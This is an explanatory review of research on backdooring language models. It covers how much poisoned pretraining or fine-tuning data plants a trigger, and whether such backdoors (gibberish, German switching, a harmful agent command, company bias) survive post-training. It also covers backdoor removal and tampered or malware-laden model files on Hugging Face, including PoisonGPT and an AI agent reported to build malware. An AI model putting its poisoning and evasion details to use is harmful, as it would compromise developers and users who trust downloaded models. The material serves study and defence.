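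In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyzed a model simple enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. They calculated how strong, and therefore how conspicuous, a trigger must be when a fraction *π* of one class is poisoned. If the neuron can only weigh features that were fixed in advance, the required strength grows in proportion to *π*^(−1/2). If it can learn a new feature, which will tend to be the trigger itself, the strength grows only as *π*^(−1/4). Cutting the poisoned fraction by a factor of 10,000 then requires a trigger 10 times as strong, instead of 100 times. They found a similar gap in experiments with small image classifiers.

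This calculation helps explain why a tiny share of poisoned text can be enough to backdoor a network that learns its own features, but not why the number of poisoned documents needed would stay constant. It assumes unlimited data, so it includes a poisoning rate but no document count. In the calculation, a lower rate still makes the attack somewhat harder.

### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

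Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned small models on poisoned examples that had little or no effect by themselves. Adding clean examples of the same kind, without the trigger, created a backdoor. In one experiment, 5,000 poisoned examples alone never made a model answer in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples, the model answered in German 72% of the time with the trigger and never without it.

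They think the clean examples work by contrast. If a model sees strange answers only to questions about Plumbury, and those questions all follow one format, it cannot tell whether the strangeness goes with the town or the format. Normal answers to questions about other towns in the same format show that it goes with the town. Unrelated clean data helped much less or not at all, which fits this explanation.

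Even with clean data, the backdoor needed a minimum amount of poison. With 100,000 clean examples, one of the models needed about 500 poisoned ones before it learned to answer in German. The researchers built the contrast into their data deliberately and did not test pretraining, so nobody knows how often it would arise by accident in a web corpus. Still, the finding is evidence against judging a dataset by its poisoning rate. When the researchers held the total at 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest with 30% of them poisoned and disappeared when all of them were. A developer who tested a suspicious batch by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

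### How far the result reaches

The largest model in the pretraining experiment had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Olmo's developers used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about 23 times as many, and the JoyAI-LLM Flash team used 20.7 trillion. In a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens, 250 documents would make up about 0.000002% of the text. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant over a twentyfold range of model sizes. That is some reason to expect the same beyond that range, but the experiment can't rule out an increase there. Developers also often train well past the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, and Souly and colleagues tested at most 40.

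The behaviours were also simple. Producing gibberish and switching to German are abrupt changes that a model can make in the same way whatever the question, while writing subtly flawed code requires it to do something different each time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

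Some attacks have needed far more poisoned data. In their review of earlier work, Clarke and colleagues note that Rando and Tramèr, who poisoned human feedback, needed at least about 5% of the preference data to plant a backdoor that worked on all requests. This doesn't contradict the newer result, because it is a share rather than a count and comes from a different stage of training, but it shows that a small number of poisoned examples is not enough for every method.

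The 72 models also never went through post-training, and nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the experiment that adds it. Hu and colleagues came closest in October 2026, with some runs using 250 poisoned documents in their work on agents. In those runs, the backdoor never worked after post-training at any of the three model sizes, which went up to 4 billion parameters. They ran each combination only once, and both the behaviour and the later training were more demanding than in the original, so either could explain the failure.

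It is also unclear whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or the total amount of poisoned text. All the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment were broadly similar in length, so the results are consistent with either a need for 250 documents or a need for 420,000 tokens. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted in their saved pages averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain only about 3% as much text as the 250 documents did. If the amount of text matters, an attacker using comments would need far more than the roughly 190,000 attempts that their figures imply.

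## Whether a backdoor survives later training

The models in the 250-document experiment never went through post-training, so nobody knows whether their backdoor would have reached users. Other researchers have post-trained poisoned models since 2024, and whether the planted behavior survived has depended heavily on what it was. Gibberish in response to a trigger lasted, as did a harmful command in a small agent. A planted willingness to help with dangerous requests did not last, and a preference for one company over another mostly faded. The models that these teams poisoned during pretraining and then post-trained had at most 7 billion parameters.

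### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

Post-training may miss a backdoor because the trigger rarely comes up, which is also why extra clean text may not dilute one. If none of the developer's example conversations mentions Plumbury, the model never gives its Saturn report while training on them, so there is no mistake to correct. Reinforcement learning has the same limitation, because it rewards or penalises only what the model does.

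Later training can still remove a backdoor as a side effect. The weights that produce the Saturn report also help to produce other text, so adjusting them for that text may gradually damage the backdoor. Post-training may also teach the model the opposite of the planted behaviour. If the word "Plumbury" made the chatbot help with dangerous requests, thousands of examples of refusing such requests might override the backdoor even though none of them contained the word.

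Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested how much it matters whether the trigger appears in later training. They took six models containing up to eight harmless backdoors each, such as switching to French or writing in capitals, and trained one copy of each on about 84 million tokens of ordinary web text. Other copies got similar text in which 1% of the samples contained one of the triggers, followed by normal writing. Training on ordinary text left the backdoors as strong as before, while training on text with a trigger in it removed that trigger's backdoor. This is good evidence that clean training can leave a backdoor in place simply because the trigger never appears. But 84 million tokens is a short training run, and a longer one might have weakened the backdoors.

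Post-training can make a backdoor more effective. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives and doesn't reliably answer questions or run commands. Once it learns to do these things in post-training, it may also carry out a planted behaviour that it couldn't before.

### The first tests, in 2024

People usually cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024) for the claim that backdoors survive safety training. In that study, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning models on a large amount of malicious data, and found that later safety training on clean data could fail to remove them. According to Souly and colleagues, these backdoors were more likely to persist in large models.

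However, Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, call this a key limitation, because it is unclear whether a real attacker would have access to the model between pretraining and safety training. An attacker who can only publish web pages would not have that access. The objection applies less to an attacker who offers a tampered model for download.

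Zhang and colleagues planted behaviours during pretraining, one of four in each poisoned model. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then post-trained the models to be helpful and safe, first on clean example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after post-training |
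|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Lasted, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private instructions | Yes | Lasted, and was stronger in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent loss of safety |
| Favouring one product over another, or a false claim over a true one | No | Lasted as a consistent bias |

Without the trigger, models with the gibberish backdoor produced no more gibberish than clean ones. The team compared the prompt-repeating backdoor with a hand-written request designed to get the same text out of a clean model. In models with more than a billion parameters, the backdoor extracted more than the request did, and its advantage grew when the attacker could try several times.

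Zhang and colleagues count a behaviour as persistent if poisoned models still differ measurably from clean ones after post-training, so even a small remaining effect qualifies. The gibberish result easily meets a stricter standard. The result on products and false claims is harder to interpret because the team compared the probabilities the model assigned to two opposing answers, and a model can assign a higher probability to one of them without usually producing it.

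The third backdoor failed, but the experiment can't show whether safety training removed it or the models never properly learned it. The poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones by the team's measure, yet the trigger still changed their answers drastically, often into incoherent text. The researchers had trained their models for only about 5% as long as a full Olmo run at the time, and they suggest the models may not have been capable enough to answer harmful requests coherently. If so, safety training might have had less to overcome than it would in a stronger model.

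Zhang and colleagues repeated the gibberish test at lower poisoning rates. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly survived at 0.001%, but not at 0.0001%. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million poisoned tokens, only about two and a half times as many as the 250 documents contained. This gives some reason to think that the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' later experiment would also have survived post-training, at least with a little more poisoned text. Souly and colleagues still call the earlier findings on survival inconclusive, partly because Zhang and colleagues trained their largest models on less text than the usual rule of thumb recommends.

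### How quickly more clean pretraining weakens a backdoor

A backdoor can weaken before post-training begins, because pretraining continues after the model has learned from a poisoned page. Souly and colleagues tested this with the Pythia model they had taught to switch from English to German. Once the attack success rate had reached nearly 100%, they continued pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, with one batch of text per step.

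The researchers tried three versions, which differed only in how they had mixed the poison into the batches. The success rate fell slowly, at a different speed in each version. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Because they had only three cases, the researchers declined to say what made some backdoors last longer.

Pythia's full training takes about 142,000 steps, so 1,700 steps is little more than 1% of it. A backdoor that weakens slowly over those steps might vanish by the end of a full run, or it might level off. The researchers think continued clean training may eventually remove backdoors in certain settings, and three curves are too little evidence for a much stronger claim.

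The test also differs from web poisoning in that all of the poison came before all of the clean text. In a real corpus the planted pages would be scattered throughout, so the model would keep training on new ones while the effect of the old ones faded. A long stretch of purely clean text would come only if the developer finished training on more carefully chosen data, as the Olmo team did, and even that data included web pages. Hu and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well poison survives this kind of stage.

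### A company preference that mostly faded

In 2026, two teams tracked planted behaviour from pretraining through post-training and got nearly opposite results. Graf and colleagues studied bias of the kind a public relations campaign might want. They chose three pairs of competitors (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and trained models of five sizes on web text containing claims that the first company in each pair was better. They then trained each model on clean conversations and safety examples, going through the data twice.

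The team scored each model by giving it new questions about the same companies and comparing the likelihood of two answers that were identical except for swapped company names. An unbiased model would favour the planted company about half the time, and the clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points higher the models poisoned at a rate of 0.1% scored than clean models of the same size.

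| Parameters | Before instruction training | After instruction training | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The two largest models lost nearly all of the effect. The scores are based on 20 new questions for each pair of companies, so a remaining effect of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

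Using less poison made surprisingly little difference after instruction training. In the largest model, a poisoning rate of 0.001% left a preference of 2.3 points, compared with 2.6 points at 0.1%. This could mean that a small preference survives however little poison is used, or that these preferences are all noise.

The figures in the table come from the most conspicuous of three formats for the planted text, which a filter could easily catch. With the least conspicuous format, which resembled ordinary comments, the preference was nearly as strong before instruction training, but no measurable preference remained afterwards in the two largest models.

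### A harmful command that lasted

In their study of agents, Hu and colleagues pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens with a poisoning rate of 0.1%. They then post-trained the models on clean conversations and command-line tasks, on pairs of safer and less safe answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check. Both triggers were meant to produce the same harmful command. One was everyday wording from users' requests, and the other was an unusual string.

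After all this training, the agent with 4 billion parameters had an attack success rate of 92.7% with the everyday trigger and 10.5% with the unusual one. The team gave the agent each of about 1,000 requests 32 times and counted a request as a success if the harmful command appeared in at least one of the 32 tries. The rates for a single try are much lower.

| Parameters | Everyday trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Everyday trigger, single try | Unusual trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Unusual trigger, single try |
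|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The two ways of counting also show how unevenly the backdoor worked. If every request had the same chance *p* of setting it off on each try, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − *p*)³²

For the unusual trigger in the largest model, *p* is 1.8%, which gives a predicted figure of about 44%. The real figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of requests. The backdoor worked about one time in six on those requests and never on the other 90%.

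Hu and colleagues prefer to measure success over 32 tries because an agent in use would meet the trigger many times, and an attacker may need only one success. This fairly measures the danger to a company with many users. For one person making one request, the relevant figure is the single-try rate, which is still very high at 50.9% for the everyday trigger.

The backdoor became more effective during post-training. Right after pretraining, the largest model's success rate over 32 tries with the everyday trigger averaged 30.2%. It rose to 92.0% after training on example conversations and tasks, and the two later stages barely changed it. The researchers think the pretrained model had not yet learned the chat format in which they tested it. A developer who checked only the pretrained model could badly underestimate a backdoor.

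The team ran convincing controls to confirm that the poison was responsible. Clean models given the same requests never produced the harmful command, and the post-trained poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of 300 command-line tasks. When the researchers removed the unusual trigger from requests that contained it, or replaced it with something neutral, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of tries. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on general benchmarks, with averages of 58.5% and 58.3% at the largest size.

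The high success rates apply to only one of the two kinds of poisoned document the team tried. With the other kind, the largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 3.2% of requests with the everyday trigger and on almost none with the unusual one. The most successful combination of document and trigger achieved 92.7%, and an attacker who couldn't compare combinations might do far worse.

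### Less poison and uneven results

The success rate fell steeply when Hu and colleagues reduced the amount of poison. They tested this most fully with the unusual trigger in the largest model, which they trained once at each poisoning rate.

| Poisoning rate | At least once in 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

Some of the backdoor survived even at the lowest of these rates, since the command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, but the effect was tiny. A poisoning rate of 0.0005% meant 2,500 short documents totaling about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 documents that had been enough for the gibberish backdoor. With that much poison, the agent produced the harmful command about once in 1,400 tries. The success rate was higher at 0.0005% than at 0.01%, probably by chance.

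The everyday trigger, which had looked much more dangerous, did worse at low poisoning rates. The team tested it at rates of 0.003% and below, using at most 2,500 poisoned documents, and its success rate was zero in every agent after post-training. At the largest size, they tested only 250 poisoned documents. Nobody has tested rates between 0.003% and 0.1%, so it is unclear how much poison this backdoor needs.

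Results also varied a lot between models trained in the same way. At a rate of 0.1%, three runs of the largest model with the unusual trigger ended between 3.8% and 20.0% over 32 tries. For the middle-sized model with the everyday trigger, the range was 24.4% to 83.5%.

This variation weakens the claim that larger models are more vulnerable. The averages at 0.1% do rise with model size for both triggers, and the comparison is fair because all three sizes trained on the same amount of text. But in the runs with 50,000 documents and the unusual trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model ended at 20.8% and the 4-billion-parameter model at 0.8%. The smaller model had trained on a smaller amount of clean text, which may have helped the backdoor, and each figure comes from one run. The claim has reasonable support at the highest poisoning rate, but little at the lower rates that someone poisoning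 web text could more plausibly achieve.

### Why the results differ

The disagreement most likely arises because post-training covers some behaviours but not others. Many examples teach an assistant to answer questions fairly and informatively, which probably works against a planted habit of praising one company. But almost nothing in clean post-training data shows an assistant what to do when a particular trigger appears. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that post-training can teach an agent to use its tools without correcting what it learned about the trigger.

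Results on planted compliance with harmful requests fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues found no loss of safety after safety training, which deals only with such requests. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar result for a backdoor planted later, during fine-tuning. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90%. Clean preference training on harmless answers then deactivated the backdoor, so the models behaved the same with and without the trigger.

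The agents' safety training used pairs of conversational answers, while the backdoor consisted of running a command, so it is not surprising that the success rate hardly moved. The safety training was also brief, using 9,369 pairs and taking less than half an hour, compared with four and a half days of pretraining for the largest model. The reinforcement learning that followed used only 200 tasks. The backdoor survived every stage, but most of the clean training it survived was in the first stage.

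*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean fine-tuning substantially reduced attack success in backdoored agents that write software. Subsequent reinforcement learning preserved the remaining attack success, and in some settings increased it. This may be because an agent that rarely meets the trigger in training is rarely penalised for the planted behaviour. It is not known whether longer or more varied training would have removed the backdoors completely.

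The subject of post-training can't explain every result, though. Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors survived safety training, perhaps because the team used so much malicious data to plant them. Zhang and colleagues' product preferences also lasted, but Graf and colleagues deliberately imitated that test and got a conflicting result. Some of the conflict may come from wording, because a remnant of two or three points might count as persistent under Zhang and colleagues' definition. Zhang and colleagues' models were also up to five times larger, and the two teams used different clean data.

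An influence can also last without a trigger. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models behaved better when trained on more text in which AI behaves well, and that the improvement persisted through fine-tuning and preference training. This may be because a general attitude to how an AI should act is harder to remove than an opinion about two carmakers, or because there was more text teaching it.

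The way each team measured success also matters, because Hu and colleagues' test could detect a much fainter remnant of a backdoor. Graf and colleagues looked for a shift in likelihood, and even before instruction training their most strongly poisoned models favoured the planted company only about three times in four. Hu and colleagues looked for one particular command that a clean model would never produce, and counted it even if it appeared only once in 32 tries.

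The opposite trends with size still need explaining. The smallest agent and the largest model in the company study both had about a billion parameters, so the trends can't be two parts of a single curve. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. Larger models may also learn more from the later training itself. If so, they would lose a planted opinion faster when post-training works against it, but lose a backdoor more slowly when post-training doesn't address it. No experiment has tested this by planting both kinds of behaviour in the same models.

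### Later training that targets backdoors

Backdoors may survive later training because the trigger is missing from the clean data. Adding the trigger to that data removed the targeted backdoors in experiments by Bouger and colleagues, but a developer has to know the trigger to do this.

Searching the training corpus for strange responses may not reveal a backdoor. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response that appeared nowhere in their training text. The poisoned samples taught it indirectly and made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and the models did as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks. The team wanted to help dataset owners prove that somebody had trained on their data, but they acknowledge that the same approach could plant something harmful. For now, a standard quality filter would stop it, since the filter rated every poisoned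 sample as low quality. The largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, and the team left the effect of post-training to future work.

Bouger and colleagues found a possible way to remove backdoors whose triggers are unknown. Training a model to ignore one trigger often weakened other backdoors too. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for instance, removing the backdoor that switched it to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. A developer could therefore plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of removing an attacker's as well. The method worked poorly against backdoors that made the model write one fixed sentence, which is worrying because the harmful command in the agent study was also a fixed piece of text.

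*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar two-step treatment for agents. In 115 experiments, planting a harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and removing the harmless one then eliminated almost all the rest. When an agent had four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36%. Training the agent to ignore one known trigger still removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors. These agents had acquired their backdoors through fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to backdoors from pretraining. Some backdoors also survived, so a developer would still want to monitor the agent's behavior.

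Harmless backdoors could also help settle how much survives in larger models. Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers plant some in their own large pretraining runs and check what remains at the end. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, describes planting two triggers as such a test. Each trigger makes the model switch language and was trained with 25,600 poisoned samples. The triggers worked more than 89% of the time in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, and more than 98% of the time in those with 8 billion and 24 billion. Because the models are public, other researchers can post-train them in different ways and measure how much of the planted behaviour remains.

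## Poisoned models offered for download

The Gaperon team announced the two triggers it had planted. An attacker could publish a backdoored model without disclosing the backdoor, and would not need to get any text through a web crawl. Experiments since 2020 have shown that such a backdoor can survive further training by the user. But the malicious models that people have found on public sites instead contain hidden code or instructions that attack the user's computer.

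### Why most developers start from someone else's model

Few organisations can afford to pretrain a model, so a hospital or a small software firm will usually download a pretrained one and fine-tune it on its own examples. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, points out that the team that trains a large general-purpose model is generally not the team that uses it. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, see exciting possibilities in open models for people who lack the expertise or computing power to train their own, but argue that these models also carry serious supply-chain risks, some of which attackers have already exploited.

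Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model, is the most widely used source of downloadable models. It had 3.27 million public model repositories in late November 2026, according to Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026).

People who run a model on their own computer often download a compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. Someone other than the original developer usually made the copy, so users rely on that person as well as the developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, counted 61 publishers across 198 of the most popular repositories of compressed models.

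Because people download models this way, an attacker can plant a backdoor without poisoning crawled text. The prankster with the Plumbury joke could take an open model, train it to add the weather on Saturn, check that the backdoor works and upload the result. Weight poisoning means altering a model's weights to plant a behaviour and then passing the model on.

Press reports often use "poisoned" or "malicious" for two separate dangers. One is a working model with a backdoor in its learned weights, which does no harm when someone opens the file but causes damage later through its output. The other is a malicious model file that runs an attacker's code on the computer, perhaps to steal passwords, and needn't contain a working model. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* ("They wanted to run Qwen2 but started a crypto farm"), reports that the firm Pluto Security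 found mass impersonation of popular models on Hugging Face, and that one of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

### Backdoors that survive a user's fine-tuning

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) tested whether a backdoor would last if the victim fine-tuned the tampered model before using it. Early work on weight poisoning had assumed that the victim would use the model as it was. They tampered with BERT, a 2018 language model, and then fine-tuned it as an ordinary user would, to judge whether film reviews were positive, posts were offensive or emails were spam. The backdoor was meant to make the classifier label a review positive, a post harmless or an email genuine whenever the trigger appeared. The table gives the attack success rates for the most durable of the three versions they tried.

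| Task | After ordinary fine-tuning | After harsher fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 50% to 63% |
| Offensive posts | 97% to 100% | 82% to 100% |
| Spam | about 60% | no result, because training failed |

The ranges cover attackers who had the victim's fine-tuning data and attackers who had only data for a similar task. For film reviews, the choice of data made no difference under ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on clean reviews was about 92%, compared with 93% for an untampered model. It did matter for spam, where an attacker without the victim's data got a classifier whose score on clean emails fell from 99 to 69, a drop any user would notice.

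"Harsher" fine-tuning uses a higher learning rate and smaller batches, which change the weights more. Users can apply this partial defence without knowing the trigger, but it lowered even the untampered film-review model's accuracy by two points, and at least half of the attacks still worked.

Kurita and colleagues had to know roughly what task the victim would train the model for. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BadPre*, removed that requirement. They tampered with BERT once, then fine-tuned it for ten tasks, including answering questions and picking out names. All ten models inherited the backdoor. On clean text, most scored within 1% of an untampered model, though one lost nearly 8%. With the trigger present, scores fell by about 20% to 100%. On film reviews, accuracy dropped from 92% to 51%, about as good as guessing.

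This attack spoils answers but doesn't let the attacker choose them, which probably makes it less useful to anyone who wants a particular outcome. The backdoor also caused only part of one of the largest drops, a fall to zero on a task about whether sentences are grammatical. Adding the trigger cut even the untampered model's score on that task from 54 to 32. Still, the experiment shows that a single tampered model can affect projects its author knows nothing about.

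Both studies used classifiers built on a model that is small by current standards. Evidence on chatbots and agents is more mixed, because whether a backdoor survives in them depends heavily on what the later training covers.

### The PoisonGPT demonstration

In 2023 the company Mithril Security uploaded a tampered language model to Hugging Face to show that this was possible. Huynh and Hardouin describe in *PoisonGPT* how they changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the altered model named Yuri Gagarin. They uploaded it under a publisher name that closely resembled EleutherAI's.

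They then ran the original and altered models through a benchmark on hateful language, and the scores differed by only 0.1%. This is limited evidence that the change was hard to detect, because a test of hateful language is unlikely to include questions about the moon. The false fact was also less hidden than most backdoors. Its trigger, if it can be called one, was an ordinary question that any pupil might ask a history chatbot, and the error would be obvious to most teachers.

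The demonstration provides little evidence of how easily people are fooled. Huynh and Hardouin give no count of downloads. According to the AI Incident Database, the fake page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, though the warning did not mention that the model was rigged. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril Security publicly admitted what it had done, not because a scan had detected the bad model. The company was also promoting a product for proving where models come from, which gave it a reason to present the danger as severe.

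### Model files that run an attacker's code

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that pickle, the default format in the popular toolkit PyTorch, stores a model as a series of instructions for rebuilding it, not just as a list of numbers. Those instructions can include running other code, and opening the file runs them.

Several of the poisoned models found early on may have been tests. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes one from 2024 that tried to open a remote connection from the user's machine. It seemed to come from a South Korean research network, which suggests that security researchers made it.

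Larger scans have since given a better idea of how common such files are. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a program that runs each model in isolation and records what it does to the computer. They applied it to 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, about one in 2,600. They found none among 40,000 models on two other sites, ModelScope and Kaggle. They describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One would have given an attacker control of the user's computer, and people had downloaded it 108 times in three days when the scan caught it. The other collected information about the machine and sent it out.

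By 19 August the same program had checked another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, again including two real-world cases. The program caught one of these within an hour of its upload, but it already had 126 downloads. Automated programs may have made many of those downloads, so the count is a poor guide to the number of victims.

Düzgün searched every public repository on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models from two sources, downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two contained a program for controlling a Windows computer remotely. The total is much lower than in the other scan because all five were in one file format, GGUF, which is common for compressed models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face disabled all five, but a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site for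 sharing models.

Attackers have also begun to automate the work. On 24 November the security company JFrog described an AI agent that had published fake models designed to steal login details. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the agent triggered its own malware while testing it and exposed its passwords. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

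Developers use suspect files despite public warnings. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, found that 3,757 (22%) of the 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged were mentioned in the code of at least one public project. Other developers had fine-tuned flagged models to make 419 new ones. In the sample of code they studied closely, the researchers found no sign that anyone had checked where a model came from.

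Many flags only warn that a file could run code, so a flagged model is not necessarily malicious. One flagged model, a classifier with over 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 code repositories and was the basis for 24 other models. These figures suggest how far a hidden problem in a popular model could spread, though the flag does not prove that this model harmed anyone.

### What the available checks establish

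Model-sharing sites and software companies have introduced several useful safeguards, but a model can pass all of them and still have a backdoor in its weights.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Why a backdoor may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights-only file format | The file contains data and no code | A backdoor is made of ordinary weights |
| Repository scan | The scanner recognised nothing malicious | Scanners look for code, and a backdoor needs none |
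| Publisher verification | The upload came from the named account | The publisher may be dishonest or may have trained on poisoned text |
| Digital signature | Nobody has changed the file since a known party signed it | The backdoor may already have been there |
| Exact rebuild of a compressed copy | The copy matches the original | The original may have the backdoor |

The best-known weights-only format is safetensors, which Hugging Face developed to replace pickle. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports the result of an outside security audit. The format protects well against malicious code in the weights file, but it could still store the altered GPT-J-6B that gives false information about the moon landing.

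Formats and settings that restore a model's structure as well as its weights are harder to secure. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in options that toolkits advertised as secure. Each flaw let a file run an attacker's code, and some were in a setting called "safe mode". In the paper's survey, such labels led users to trust the options more than the protection justified.

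Scans have a different weakness, because the same code can be harmless in one model and harmful in another. Ali and Case ran four existing scanners on their 41 malicious models, and the scanners caught between 29% and 93% of them. That comparison favours their own program, because it had found all 41. In a fairer test on 10,000 models, the existing scanners together flagged 565, of which only eight were malicious. Their own program caught five of those eight. JFrog describes a false alarm in which scanners marked a harmless test file as unsafe even though its name identified it as benign.

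A stricter approach lets a file use only the functions that its type of model is known to need. In Ali and Case's tests, a tool that works this way blocked all 84 malicious files but also rejected 51 of 252 harmless ones. Hugging Face, which scans every uploaded file, warns that its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final decision to the user.

Since the scanners look for code, their results also provide almost no evidence about how common backdoored weights are. None of the real cases above involved a backdoor in the weights. Attackers may find malware quicker and more profitable, or such backdoors may exist unnoticed.

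Publisher verification lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to Hugging Face under that exact name, as Huynh and Hardouin acknowledge, so their trick depended on users misreading the name. Verification also depends on the site's own security. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026, but does not mention any altered models.

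### Signatures and rebuilt copies

A digital signature lets users check a file without having to trust the site that hosts it. The publisher's software computes a fingerprint *H* of the model, like the hashes that protect image datasets, and signs it. The user checks that the signature belongs to the expected publisher and that

*H*(downloaded model) = *H*(signed model)

At an industry meeting in September 2024, one participant described confirming that a downloaded model was genuine and untampered as an open problem (*S3C2 Summit 2024-09*, 2025). In April 2025, a group including staff from Google and NVIDIA released a tool for this. According to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), it works with models of any format or size. It can also record each signature in a public log, so a company would see if an employee signed a model without permission.

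The tool helps only if publishers sign everything that affects the model's behaviour and users check the signatures. A download often includes settings and templates that shape each prompt before the model receives it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers often sign only some of the files, such as the weights, which leaves the others open to tampering.

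A valid signature doesn't show that a model is free of backdoors. If Plumbury's prankster signs the altered model, the signature is genuine. An honest company that had unknowingly trained on poisoned text would sign its model too. Hugging Face likewise says that signed uploads guarantee a file's origin but not its safety. Kurita and colleagues wrote in 2020 that users can trust a checked file only as far as they trust whoever supplied it.

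Compressed copies need a further check because the original developer's signature doesn't cover them. The person who made the copy can sign it, but that signature doesn't prove the copy matches the original. The only sure way to check is to repeat the compression and compare the results. Liu and Tsai found that none of their 198 repositories recorded enough detail for an outsider to do this directly. By comparison, outsiders can rebuild over 96% of the software packages in Debian, a widely used operating system.

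The fix looks fairly easy. In four repositories that disclosed more than most, Liu and Tsai worked out two missing settings and rebuilt seven of eight compressed files exactly. If publishers recorded those settings, others could rebuild the files too. A successful rebuild would rule out tampering during compression, but it would also reproduce any backdoor in the original.

Ideally, a user could trace a model's weights back to its training corpus. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which describes the signing tool, calls trusted records of how a model was trained "a future step". *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) finds no efficient way to tie proof about training data to the resulting model. Huynh and Hardouin note that repeating the training to check the weights would often cost too much, and that randomness in hardware and software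 makes an exact match practically impossible.

A perfect training record might prove that a developer used a particular Common Crawl snapshot, but it would not show whether any pages in that snapshot had been poisoned. Finding out whether the weights contain a backdoor requires testing the weights themselves, which is much harder.

### Compared with poisoning the web

To publish a tampered model, an attacker needs an account on a sharing site, an open model to start from and enough computing power to alter it. An attacker who poisons web text doesn't need the model or the computing power, but has to place text on a great many pages and may never learn whether it worked. Publishing a model is therefore easier and more reliable for most attackers.

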